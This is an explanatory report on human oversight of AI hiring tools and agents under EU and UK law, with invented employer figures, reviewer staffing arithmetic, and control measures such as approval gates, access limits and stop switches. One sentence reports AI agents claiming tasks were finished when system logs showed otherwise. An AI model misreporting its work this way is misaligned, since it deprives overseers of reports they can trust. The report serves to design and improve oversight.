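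### Penalties for disagreeing

Participants in these experiments did not risk a reprimand for overruling the AI, but real reviewers sometimes do. In Poland's job centres, for example, managers discouraged advisers from overriding the system. The experiments may therefore understate how often staff go along with a system they doubt.

The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 professionals, who generally put their employer's interests before challenging its norms and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. This may be because they feel responsibility has passed to whoever told them to use it.

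Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a way to justify their overrides. This could protect a recruiter who has a good reason to disagree, but the researchers did not test it, and none of the other experiments measured the effect of compulsory reasons. If recruiters had to write a reason only when they reversed a red score, disagreeing would take a minute instead of the one click needed to agree. Requiring a reason for every rejection would remove that extra work for disagreeing, though recruiters might soon start pasting in the same sentence.

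### False reassurance or bad design?

Some researchers take these results as evidence against relying on human oversight at all. In the best-known version of this argument, Green says that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look safe. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written for Brookings, the University of Washington researchers argue that human-in-the-loop policies fall short because people cannot adequately identify and correct AI bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that both deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume that a human will always catch a system's mistakes.

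Critics could object that the experiments tested bad oversight. In most of them, one person worked at a screen with no colleague to ask, no rule on when to override the AI and no information about how earlier decisions had turned out. The Supervisor concludes that organisations should give reviewers enough time, proper training, fair working conditions and a clear interface. Gaudeul and colleagues want feedback for reviewers and regular monitoring of the final decisions.

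The radiologists were all qualified and the advice all came from GPT-4, but the share who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 25 to 80 per cent depending on how the advice was presented. This is good evidence that how often people follow wrong advice is not fixed.

But the reply does not defend an organisation whose oversight resembles that in the experiments. The invented employer's recruiters also work alone, with a coloured score and no feedback, and usually with less time than the doctors had. Better oversight is still mostly a proposal, since none of these studies tested the full set of improvements in daily work. An organisation has little basis for telling applicants that a human will catch the tool's mistakes until it has measured how often its own reviewers catch them.

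The experiments measured how reviewers behave once a system is in use. They did not test one part of Green's argument, that the promise of a reviewer persuades organisations to buy systems they would otherwise reject. Better screens and training would not answer that objection, and might make a poor system easier to sell.

### From the laboratory to work, and to stronger systems

Several of these experiments used qualified professionals, so a lack of training alone does not explain the results. The University of Washington participants were members of the public, but previous hiring experience made no clear difference to their choices. The mammogram results suggest that a deployer should expect experienced staff to catch more errors than beginners but still miss many.

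The size of the effects is much less certain. The University of Washington participants spent about 25 minutes on the experiment, and the doctors in Pakistan had 75. The doctors were not treating real patients, and the European applicants could gain or lose only a small payment, so participants may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew that researchers were studying them and met far more errors than usual, which may have made them more careful. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases rather than live consultations. Only the colonoscopy research followed professionals through months of ordinary work, and it measured their skill without AI rather than their ability to correct its errors.

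GPT-4, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1 all have stronger successors, which make fewer mistakes, so a reviewer who defers to them will be right more often. The remaining mistakes may be harder to find, because they are rarer and the surrounding text is more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people too trusting, but found no study that tested this directly.

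Overriding a better system is also riskier. With the invented employer's present figures, recruiters who caught all 150 wrong red scores would also send forward 150 unsuitable applicants if their false-alarm rate were just over 5 per cent. If a better tool made only 30 such mistakes in 3,000, recruiters who caught them all would send forward as many unsuitable applicants at a false-alarm rate of just 1 per cent. The employer might accept that, since an unnecessary interview takes an hour and a wrongful rejection can deprive someone of a job. A hospital might not, if each false alarm meant treating a healthy patient.

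## Choosing where people review, monitor or stop the system

A reviewer at the wrong point in a process cannot correct the errors that matter, so a deployer has to decide where to place people before deciding how many it needs.

The deployer first lists each point at which an output changes what happens to someone. For each point, it notes whether it can reverse the effect, how quickly the effect occurs, and what information a reviewer could have that the system lacks. It then chooses an oversight arrangement for each point, which may differ from one point to the next.

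### Where an output changes what happens

Damage often happens before the final decision, which is the most obvious point to list for oversight. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe the usual stages of AI screening. Software extracts facts from each CV, converts them into numbers, scores how well they match the job and produces a shortlist, from which a person makes the final choice. Extraction is difficult because people lay out and word their CVs differently. If the software misses a certificate because it sits in an unusual column, the applicant has probably lost the job at the first stage, although nobody has decided to reject them. A recruiter who reads only the extracted summary won't see the certificate either.

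For the invented employer, the list might look like this.

| Point | Can the employer reverse the effect? | How soon does it arrive? | What could a recruiter know that the tool does not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool extracts facts from a CV | Yes, until the rejection goes out | At once | What the original CV says |
| The tool gives the application a colour | Yes, until the rejection goes out | At once | Whether experience described in unusual words meets the requirement |
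| The employer rejects a red applicant | Only until someone else gets the job | When the email arrives | Whether the requirement really matters for this vacancy |
| The employer invites a green applicant to interview | Yes, the interviewer can still say no | Within days | How the applicant answers questions |

The third row needs a reviewer most, because a wrong red score may never come to light.

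The last column can also show that a reviewer would be useless. For example, a recruiter who saw only a red score from a computer game that measures personality would have no basis for disagreeing with it. The employer would do better to test the game or stop using it than to ask someone to approve its results.

Speed also rules out some arrangements. Nobody can approve a car's emergency braking in time, but a person can set the braking thresholds beforehand. Recruitment is less urgent, so an employer that sends rejections within seconds does so by choice and could wait for a person to review them.

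### A gate or a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two ways a person can affect a decision. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without the person. It is corrective if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux reserve "in the loop" for constitutive involvement and "on the loop" for corrective involvement.

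Systems that need approval and systems that allow a veto can look almost identical on a screen. On an established scale of automation, a level 5 system acts only if a human approves, while a level 6 system gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. If a recruiter doesn't respond, the level 5 system sends no rejections, but the level 6 system sends them all when the time runs out.

Having a gate is little evidence that people are protected. The invented employer's recruiters are a gate, because no rejection goes out until one of them clicks, but they protect nobody if they click without reading. A person at a switch handles few cases, yet may prevent more harm if they are prepared, well informed and able to intervene. Baum and Laux apply this point to EU law. As worded, Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires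 that people be able to oversee the system effectively. They conclude that well-run monitoring may protect people better than nominal approval that would satisfy the wording of Article 22. The SCHUFA and Uber rulings have narrowed this gap, since neither court treated the human's formal role as decisive.

The argument compares monitoring done well with approval done badly, so it gives no reason to prefer monitoring to a recruiter who actually reads the application. It is also based on concepts rather than data. Which works better depends on whether the errors are visible across many decisions or only in single cases. Monitoring can reveal that a tool has started rejecting twice as many women as men, but not that it missed one applicant's certificate.

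Baum and Laux go further and define human oversight as always corrective. This definition fits awkwardly with Article 14, which creates a gate by requiring two people to confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it. However, they say they are proposing useful categories, not interpreting the Act's terms.

One person can hold both roles. A recruiter who must click on each rejection may also notice that the tool keeps misreading Dutch diplomas. But the same recruiter has a queue to clear and has grown used to the tool, so Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight, in which someone independent of the daily work looks at overall patterns and someone else checks that the organisation meets its legal duties.

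### Reviewing every case

In the first arrangement, a person reviews each case before any decision takes effect, so a mistake can be corrected before it harms anyone affected. If the review is real, it is also the employer's best way to fall outside the UK rules on solely automated decisions, which apply to each decision separately.

Human review costs more as the number of cases grows, and reviewers are more tempted to hurry. Review fails when they stop reading, and managers may not notice because the process looks the same from outside. Having reviewers may also make managers careless about the tool itself, since they can assume the reviewers will catch its mistakes.

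EU law does not require a person to step in before the effect for every high-risk system. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that Article 14(4) requires measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. They read this as requiring a person to step in beforehand if the risk left after other safeguards would otherwise be unacceptable.

### Reviewing selected cases

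A deployer with too many cases to review them all can review a selection, but how well this works depends on how it chooses them. Some banks have the system refer only the cases to which it assigns low confidence. This saves the most time, but reviewers don't see the mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

Selecting cases for review by their consequences is safer. An employer could review every rejection and no invitations, and a lender could review every refusal and no approvals. Reviewers then see every case in which an applicant may have been wrongly turned down, but the deployer has to accept some mistakes in applicants' favour. A lender might not accept many, because a borrower who cannot repay also suffers.

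Reviewing a random sample shows how often the system is wrong, but doesn't help people whose cases fall outside it. In the UK, their cases remain solely automated, since the ICO's draft rejects spot checks. The same problem arises under Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the AI Act, reviewing only selected cases can be enough if the deployer has good evidence that the rest carry little risk.

### Judging before seeing the output

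Reviewers can also record their own judgement before seeing the system's answer, so that they cannot start from it. If the two differ, a second person looks at the case. None of the experiments described earlier tested this method.

Hiding an application's colour from the recruiters achieves nothing if they know that their pile contains only red applications. The employer also has to mix in applications of other colours and hide the order of the ranking.

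Even then, the reviewer may not be fully independent. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could have reached the same judgement without the system. They describe an intensive care doctor who can override an early-warning system but has worked with it for so long that its alerts have shaped the doctor's sense of which patients are in danger. A recruiter who has seen a year of red scores may likewise have learned to distrust the kinds of CV that usually get them.

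This arrangement takes the most staff time per case, because the reviewer does the whole assessment and the tool saves none. A deployer would normally use it for its most serious decisions or for a sample of cases. In those cases, it gives the strongest evidence of meaningful human involvement under UK law and the strongest defence against a GDPR claim that the decision relied too heavily on a score.

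### Watching patterns, with the power to stop

Monitoring takes much less staff time than reviewing each decision, since one person can follow thousands of decisions through totals, averages and alerts. It can also reveal faults that no individual case would show, such as a recruitment tool rejecting women too often. The ICO expects employers that automate recruitment to look for such bias through regular testing and monthly reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

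Totals can hide a serious fault, though. Suppose an update doubled the invented tool's wrong red scores from 150 to 300 a month. The number of red applications would rise by 5 per cent, from 3,000 to 3,150, which a manager could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The manager needs a figure that measures errors, such as the share of wrong scores in a sample.

Timing also matters, because a manager who reviews last month's figures can only improve next month's decisions. Baum and Laux treat the case differently if the organisation holds its decisions until someone has reviewed the batch, because that person can still change them. An employer could make time for such a review by delaying its rejection emails for two days.

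The manager must also be able to use the power to stop the tool in practice. If switching it off would leave 6,000 applications with nobody to read them, the manager will hesitate, so the employer needs a plan for working without it.

Monitoring helps to meet the duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act to watch the system and be able to halt it. But it does not legally make any individual rejection a human decision, in Leeds or Rotterdam.

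### Reviewing on request

Review after a complaint is the only arrangement that draws on what the affected person knows. The rejected applicant can say that the certificate was on page two. This review costs little because few people ask for it, but for the same reason it cannot be the main protection. An employer can make it more useful by keeping the vacancy open until the deadline for requesting a review has passed. The law often requires it in addition to whatever else the deployer chooses.

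The table compares how far each arrangement can satisfy the law, assuming that the people involved do the work properly.

| Arrangement | Meaningful human involvement (UK) | Decision not "solely" automated (GDPR) | Oversight of a high-risk system (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | Yes | Probably, unless the decision draws strongly on the score | In part; someone must also monitor the system and be able to stop it |
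| Selected cases | Only for those cases | Probably, but only for those cases | In part, if the other cases carry little risk |
| Judgement first | Yes, with the best evidence | Yes, with the best evidence | In part, as for every case |
| Patterns, with power to stop | No | No | In part; possibly enough where the remaining risk is low |
| On request | No, but it is one of the four safeguards | No, but often compulsory | Not by itself |

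### Redesigning the invented employer's process

Suppose the invented employer hears that its recruiters click through applications without reading them. It then has them read every green and amber application, 3,000 a month, and automatically rejects red applicants.

That leaves 3,000 people unreviewed, including all 150 with a wrong red score. In their extra work, the recruiters mostly find unsuitable applicants with green scores, whom the interviewers would have found anyway. The legal position is no better, because rejections of people with red scores are still solely automated in both offices.

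A better design uses several arrangements, each at the point it suits. All its figures are invented.

1. Recruiters read every red and amber application before anyone is rejected, which makes 4,500 a month. The screen shows which requirement the tool found missing and links to the original CV. Hiring managers read the green applications when they choose whom to interview.
2. For one application in ten, the tool hides the colour until the recruiter has recorded a judgement. These 450 applications include 300 red ones, of which about 15 have a wrong score, mixed with 150 amber ones. A second recruiter decides whenever the first one disagrees with the tool.
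3. Rejection emails wait for two working days. During that time, a manager looks at the results for each office and vacancy, and can hold the emails or switch off the tool without asking anyone. If the tool is off, recruiters take applications in order of arrival.
4. Each rejected applicant learns which requirement they did not meet and can ask a different recruiter to look again before the employer fills the vacancy.

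The recruiters now read 4,500 applications instead of 3,000. This gives them a chance to correct all 150 wrong scores before the applicants are rejected, although how many applicants benefit will depend on how many of the errors the recruiters catch.

If the employer cannot afford this, it should change what the tool does before reducing the review. It could limit automatic rejection to requirements a person has set and anyone can check, such as a forklift licence. It could also write more specific job advertisements, so fewer unsuitable people apply.

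### Why approving every step of an AI agent breaks down

Review points are harder to choose for AI agents, because agents act on other software as they work through a task. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen and rank CVs, interview applicants by chat, book meetings through a calendar and write the rejection emails, and they classify such agents as high-risk. These agents can affect an applicant at many more points, and may choose the order of the steps themselves.

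Making a person approve each step is cautious, but it can take more time than staff have. If the invented employer used an agent that took ten steps for each application, people would have to give 60,000 approvals a month, or 3,000 each working day. A recruiter who spent ten seconds on each would need more than eight hours a day, which would leave no time to open CVs.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long sequences of actions. It notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have warned of approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirmation requests that they stop examining them. Anthropic's data on real use suggest that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, but also interrupt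 them more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users move from the gate to the switch. The data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

Approval requests are often uninformative. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) criticises prompts that ask only whether to allow an action, because the person cannot see what authority they are lending the agent. A useful request would show the exact operation, the system it affects, the data involved and the sources that led the agent to propose it. Nobody yet knows how many requests an agent should make. People who receive too many approve them mechanically, but with too few, a person may learn of an irreversible step only after the agent has taken it.

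*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that sending every action to a reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose.

Even a tireless reviewer who checks every step would miss some harms, because they arise only from several steps together. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. In one week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, but most of them were with students who wanted supervision. Someone approving each refusal would probably have agreed to it, and a review of the whole week would reveal the pattern only after the students had gone without help. A recruitment agent could do similar damage by offering interviews only on weekday mornings, when the calendar is free, and so losing applicants who already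 have a job.

### Limits in advance and approval of irreversible actions

Baum and colleagues propose that people should do more of the work before the agent starts. They would write down the conditions under which it may act, inspect what it did, and revise the conditions in the light of what they find. For the invented employer, the four parts of such a document might include the following:

- **Purpose:** find applicants who meet the job's requirements and arrange interviews with them.
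- **Boundaries:** the agent may read applications and propose rejections, but may not send them.
- **Considerations:** applicants with jobs or caring duties should get a fair choice of interview times.
- **Reasons to hand over:** the agent cannot read a CV, or an applicant asks for an adjustment because of a disability.

The third part might have prevented what happened on the weekday mornings. The fourth part brings a person back in at moments the employer has chosen, so these limits supplement review rather than replace it.

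A boundary is much stronger if the employer builds it into the agent's access rights as well as its instructions. In an example from Nannini and colleagues, an agent that summarises emails needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. If the recruitment agent has no access to the function that sends rejections, a misunderstood instruction cannot lead it to reject anyone. Inspectors should also rely on the records of the systems the agent works on, because researchers have found agents reporting tasks as finished when those records showed otherwise.

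Singapore's official framework for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. *Authorization Architectures* similarly lets an agent read low-risk information if the system logs it, but requires a person's fresh approval for payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. Nannini and colleagues report a rule of thumb from Spain's data protection authority that an agent should have human oversight if it combines untrusted input, sensitive data and independent action that affects people. A recruitment agent that sends its own rejections combines all three, because strangers write the CVs, which often contain sensitive details, and a rejection affects the applicant.

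If the invented employer required approval only for rejections, approvals would fall from 60,000 to about 3,000 a month, covering the same 3,000 red applicants as before. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions makes the task possible again, but the approver has the same weaknesses as any other reviewer and needs to see the CV.

Nannini and colleagues suggest that when an action is held for approval, only the steps that depend on it should wait. For example, the agent could keep booking interviews for some applicants while a recruiter considers whether to reject another.

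Stopping an agent is harder than stopping a scoring tool because the agent may be halfway through a task. The Singapore report recommends controls that the agent cannot alter and that let people slow it, pause it or shut it down. It also recommends making whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for undoing its effects where necessary. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are more doubtful, because an automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and undoing works only if there is a safe earlier state to return to. Although the employer can cancel a calendar entry, it cannot reverse the effects of a rejection that led an applicant to accept another job.

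The Singapore report would let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible if they measure reliability properly. A lack of complaints is not enough evidence, because an agent could wrongly reject 150 people a month without anyone complaining.

The ICO's draft does not treat designing a system as meaningful involvement, so setting careful limits for an agent in advance would probably not count in the UK either. If the agent then rejected applicants in Leeds without a recruiter's meaningful involvement, those applicants would be entitled to the four safeguards.

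### Can an agent meet Article 14?

Scholars disagree about whether a high-risk agent can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act. Baum and colleagues think it can in principle, because the Article requires effective oversight but does not say that it must take place at every step. They match their proposal to the abilities the Article lists. For example, inspecting the agent's record helps overseers notice unexpected performance, and the agreed reasons to hand over help them intervene. *Runtime Governance* likewise describes a pause for human approval before high-risk actions as a direct way to implement the Article.

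Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Article itself poorly suited to agents. It relies on people being able to understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and to halt or reverse its actions, which they think is naive. Agents may work too fast for this, and their reasoning is often obscure. An agent's provider may also lack the necessary information about the underlying model, which another company built.

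Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act obliges providers to specify oversight measures but does not oblige deployers to carry them out. This is overstated, because deployers must take measures to follow the instructions for use, and the provider can set out the oversight measures there. Their claim that this general duty may not clearly extend to complex arrangements for agents is more convincing.

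Nannini and colleagues take a position between these two. They think the Act can cover agents, but that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. For instance, an agent may build up a memory over months that changes how it works. If the provider cannot tell whether the agent still behaves as it did when tested, an overseer cannot be expected to know either. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, before the EU postponed these requirements, and treated them as already binding.

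The disagreement is mainly over whether the law or the technology needs to change. Baum and colleagues also doubt that today's agents meet their conditions, and say that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until the agents do. They leave open whether going ahead would breach Article 14, because that depends on each system's risks, autonomy and context.

Their proposal also has gaps that matter to an employer. It is a philosophical account that no trial has tested, and they developed it for one person supervising an agent, not for an institution with many managers. They acknowledge that written limits and regular inspections can come to give the appearance of control without changing anything.

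Whether the invented employer can meet Article 14 depends more on the type of agent it uses than on what the agent is called. An agent that reads applications, keeps a full record and proposes rejections for a recruiter to decide on has a reasonable prospect of meeting it. The employer should not use an agent for recruitment if it changes its own methods over time and sends the rejections itself, because such an agent has no reasonable prospect of meeting Article 14.

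## Giving reviewers time, training and authority

The AI Act requires deployers to choose competent, trained overseers and give them authority and support. An employer can do this only through ordinary staffing decisions: how many people to employ, what to teach them, what they may do without asking permission, and who is responsible for mistakes. A hypothetical employer might have two reviewers, one in Leeds and one in Rotterdam.

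### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They identify four conditions a person must meet to do that, and a reviewer who fails to meet any one of them is ineffective. The last column below applies the conditions to the invented employer.

| Condition | Meaning | What the employer must provide |
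|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | The reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects | A working way to reverse a red score before the rejection goes out |
| Access to the relevant facts | The reviewer knows enough to recognise a problem and choose a remedy | The original CV, the requirement the tool found missing, and time to check both |
| Self-control | The reviewer can decide what to do, keep their attention on it and carry it out | A daily limit on cases, breaks and some variety |
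| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to reduce the risk | Targets and managers that do not reward looking away |

Employers are most likely to overlook the fourth condition, partly because little in the AI Act corresponds directly to it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The invented employer's recruiters have a similar problem, because they can fill their vacancies from the green pile and gain nothing by reading the red one. The employer could give the red applications to reviewers who have no vacancies to fill.

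Self-control, by contrast, is difficult because oversight can be dull. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that almost anyone's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper that drew on workshops and the psychology of work, recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and autonomy. The invented employer could mix the colours in each reviewer's queue and let reviewers decide when to take breaks.

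The four conditions are a theory, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. An employer can at least calculate how much time reviewers need.

### The workload sum

The invented employer's two reviewers each have 120 hours a month for reviewing, after meetings, training and other duties. Their combined 240 hours allow 2.4 minutes for each of the 6,000 applications.

Suppose a proper review takes 12 minutes. In that time, a reviewer opens the CV, compares it with the job requirements, decides and writes a short note. The number of reviewers needed is the number of cases multiplied by the minutes per case, divided by the minutes each reviewer has:

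6,000 × 12 ÷ (120 × 60) = 10

A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each application can finish 30 a day. Over the 20 working days, the two current reviewers each have to finish 150 a day, so the employer has a fifth of the reviewers it needs.

The result depends heavily on the 12 minutes allowed for each application. At six minutes, the employer would need only five reviewers, and a manager who worked backwards from the existing staff would conclude that 2.4 minutes was enough. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, states that there is no ideal time per decision because it depends on the context. The employer should therefore time some careful reviews, including difficult ones, before it sets the budget. It also needs to allow for absence, because if each of the ten reviewers is away one day in ten, nobody will have time to read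 600 of the applications properly each month.

Once the employer knows how long a review takes, it can limit reviewers' workload. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) includes a maximum workload for each shift in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which is meant to help EU institutions assess their own oversight. The EDPS also suggests that people do no other work while overseeing a system. The invented employer would set the limit at 30 applications a day and leave any others until the next day. Extra time does not guarantee that reviewers catch errors, as the experiments with doctors showed, but a reviewer with only 2.4 minutes has little time to read the CV.

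### If the employer cannot hire ten people

The employer can hire more reviewers, automate openly, narrow what the tool does, or stop using it. The table compares these choices using the invented figures and assuming a full review takes 12 minutes.

| Choice | What reviewers read each month | Reviewers needed | The 150 suitable applicants with wrong red scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire for every application | All 6,000 | 10 | All get a proper review |
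| Hire for the redesigned process | 4,500 red and amber | 7.5 | All get a proper review |
| Narrow the tool's use | 3,000 in full, 1,500 for two minutes each | 5.4 | All get a review, some of them short |
| Automate red rejections openly | 1,500 amber and 300 on request | 3 | About 15 get a review |
| Drop the tool | All 6,000 | 10 | The tool no longer marks them down |

The redesigned process needs fewer reviewers because hiring managers read the green applications. The figure of 7.5 reviewers leaves out second opinions, so the employer should plan for at least eight.

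If its use were narrowed, the tool would reject applications only for failing a simple requirement, such as having a forklift licence. The table assumes that half of the red applications fail such a requirement and that a reviewer can confirm each failure in two minutes. The other half join the amber applications and get a full review.

Automating openly needs the fewest staff, but the employer must then provide the four UK safeguards. The ICO expects the employer to apply them consistently and to tell people how to challenge a decision when it gives them the decision. The figure of 15 is the earlier estimate, which assumes that one rejected applicant in ten asks for a review. Automating openly is an option mainly for the Leeds office, and only if the tool uses no sensitive data.

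If reading a CV takes as long with a score as without one, dropping the tool takes no more staff than keeping it and reviewing every application properly. This may disappoint a manager who bought the tool to save reading time, but most of that saving came from not reading the red applications. Dropping the tool would not guarantee all 150 people an interview, because human readers would also make mistakes.

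Adding reviewers is the wrong way to deal with a bad tool. The EDPS considers a system deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, and advises organisations not to deploy it until they have dealt with the risks.

For the invented employer, the best choice is to hire eight reviewers, or six if it can narrow the tool's use. If it can afford only three, it should automate in Leeds and tell applicants so. Keeping two reviewers and calling their work human oversight would be the worst choice, because it would mislead applicants and leave the reviewers to take the blame.

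### Authority to disagree

A reviewer has authority if they can reverse a score without asking anyone and without being penalised for it. The EDPS recommends stating the power to override in the task description. At the invented employer, a reversal should take effect as soon as the reviewer enters it. The risk is low because an interviewer can still turn the applicant down. A bank might reasonably require a second person to confirm an override that approves a large loan, provided it also requires one when a reviewer upholds a refusal that looks wrong.

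Reviewers with formal permission to overrule a system can still be prevented by something as trivial as not knowing how. The Dutch authority describes a manager who receives an automated warning that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees that the system has linked the warning to the wrong person, but has never been shown how to correct it. Every reviewer's training should therefore cover how to reverse a warning, and reversing one should take no more steps than confirming it.

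Targets can also take away authority. If the hypothetical employer paid a bonus for reviewing 40 applications a day, each reviewer would have nine minutes per case, and anyone who stopped to investigate a doubtful score would risk losing the bonus. A target for the override rate would be no better, since reviewers could meet it by reversing scores at random. The Dutch authority gives a more blatant example: a firm handling insurance claims formally allows its assessors to change results but tells them not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

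Fear of punishment has a similar effect. As early as 2019, the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that they could override a system without being penalised, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). An employer can still correct a reviewer who makes careless decisions, but it should apply the same standard whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the system, because wrongly confirming a red score is at least as serious a mistake as wrongly reversing one.

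Reviewers may also hesitate because a number is easier to defend than a judgement. In another of the Dutch authority's examples, software gives an applicant a nine for leadership based on a cover letter, and an interviewer who saw little sign of leadership starts to doubt their own view. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must write a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if they think they cannot explain their reasons well. The employer should accept a short reason in plain words, such as "ran a warehouse team for three years, described as volunteering".

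### Authority to stop the system

Someone must also be able to suspend the whole tool. The EDPS recommends giving overseers "stop-the-line" authority, a term from manufacturing, so that they can halt a system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a wider fault. At the invented employer, any reviewer could hold the rejections for one vacancy, and a named manager could suspend the tool in both offices.

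That manager will sometimes be ill or on holiday, so a deputy needs the same software permissions and telephone numbers, and some practice in using them. The rota should show which of the two is on duty. The deputy should not be the person who bought the tool or someone whose savings target depends on it.

The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* advises organisations to define in advance what would justify shutting a system down, who would oversee the shutdown and how essential work would continue. Staffing also affects whether that work can continue. If the manager suspended the tool for a month, two reviewers would have 240 hours to do 1,200 hours of reading. Eight reviewers could read 4,800 of the 6,000 applications, and the employer could delay some vacancies until the tool was working again.

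### What training can and cannot do

Reviewers first need to know the work itself. The Dutch authority suggests asking whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. It also expects them to understand in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results and to know basic statistics. When one person cannot master both the decision and the technology, it suggests a team that combines specialists in each.

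The EDPS recommends compulsory training before people start, covering:

- what the system can and cannot do, including how it may fail;
- exercises based on known failures and the lessons from them;
- automation bias;
- ethical decision-making.

It also recommends training for senior managers. Employers should review the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. A recruiter who has learned that the tool misreads two-column CVs may keep looking for that fault after the provider has fixed it and introduced another.

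Evidence that training works is limited. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2008 study as evidence that people who encounter a system's errors during training can become better at spotting them later. But they report that the benefits of training, and of showing confidence scores, seem inconsistent. Wrong advice still lowered the scores of the trained doctors in Pakistan. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, written before the Act's first duties applied, the economics researcher Johannes Walter says that judges have extensive legal training, but that there was little research on how to improve their use of AI advice.

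Practice on real mistakes is the most promising training method, though nobody has shown how long its effect lasts. The invented employer could give new reviewers 40 old applications, some with wrong red scores and some with correct ones, and tell them after each decision whether they were right. The mix matters because reviewers who saw only wrong scores might learn to reverse every score.

Reviewers also need to maintain their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by practising the work that the AI now does for them. The EDPS suggests testing people's decisions without the system from time to time and rotating people between tasks. Because a certificate of attendance would show only that reviewers had taken the course, those at the invented employer could spend one morning a month on applications without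 scores.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the person is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected.

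One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators wrongly inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and the designers had built a control room that misled its operators.

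In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's original automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Soon afterwards, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at a phone. Elish argues that Uber had asked one person to watch a car that usually drove itself and take over within seconds, although decades of aviation research had shown that people do this badly.

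The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Elish chose these cases to explain an idea, so they cannot show how often it happens. They also concern public blame more than legal liability.

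The Therac-25 case suggests that investigators should find out what went wrong before naming anyone as responsible. The EDPS likewise recommends analysing the root cause of each failure. At the invented employer, an investigator would ask how long the reviewer had, what the screen showed and how many other reviewers had missed similar errors.

Overseers may not see their position as the public does. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment involving a drone crash that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less closely connected to the crash than those who had one. A recruiter who can only click "reject" may likewise feel little responsibility for the result, even though the employer's records name them as the decision-maker.

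### Institutions that do not rely on trust

Better conditions help reviewers who want to do the job well, but an employer cannot be sure that every reviewer wants to. Laux argued in 2024 for building distrust into the institution. In Crick's summary of the argument, whether oversight is real or ceremonial depends on the competence, information, incentives and capacity of the organisation around the reviewer.

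An organisation should assume that some overseers will lack skill or have the wrong motives, and design the work so that their failures are discovered. Laux takes this idea from democratic theory. Voters can trust a government more readily when elections, courts and limited terms of office protect them against bad officials. Similarly, a jury has twelve members partly because one might be corrupt.

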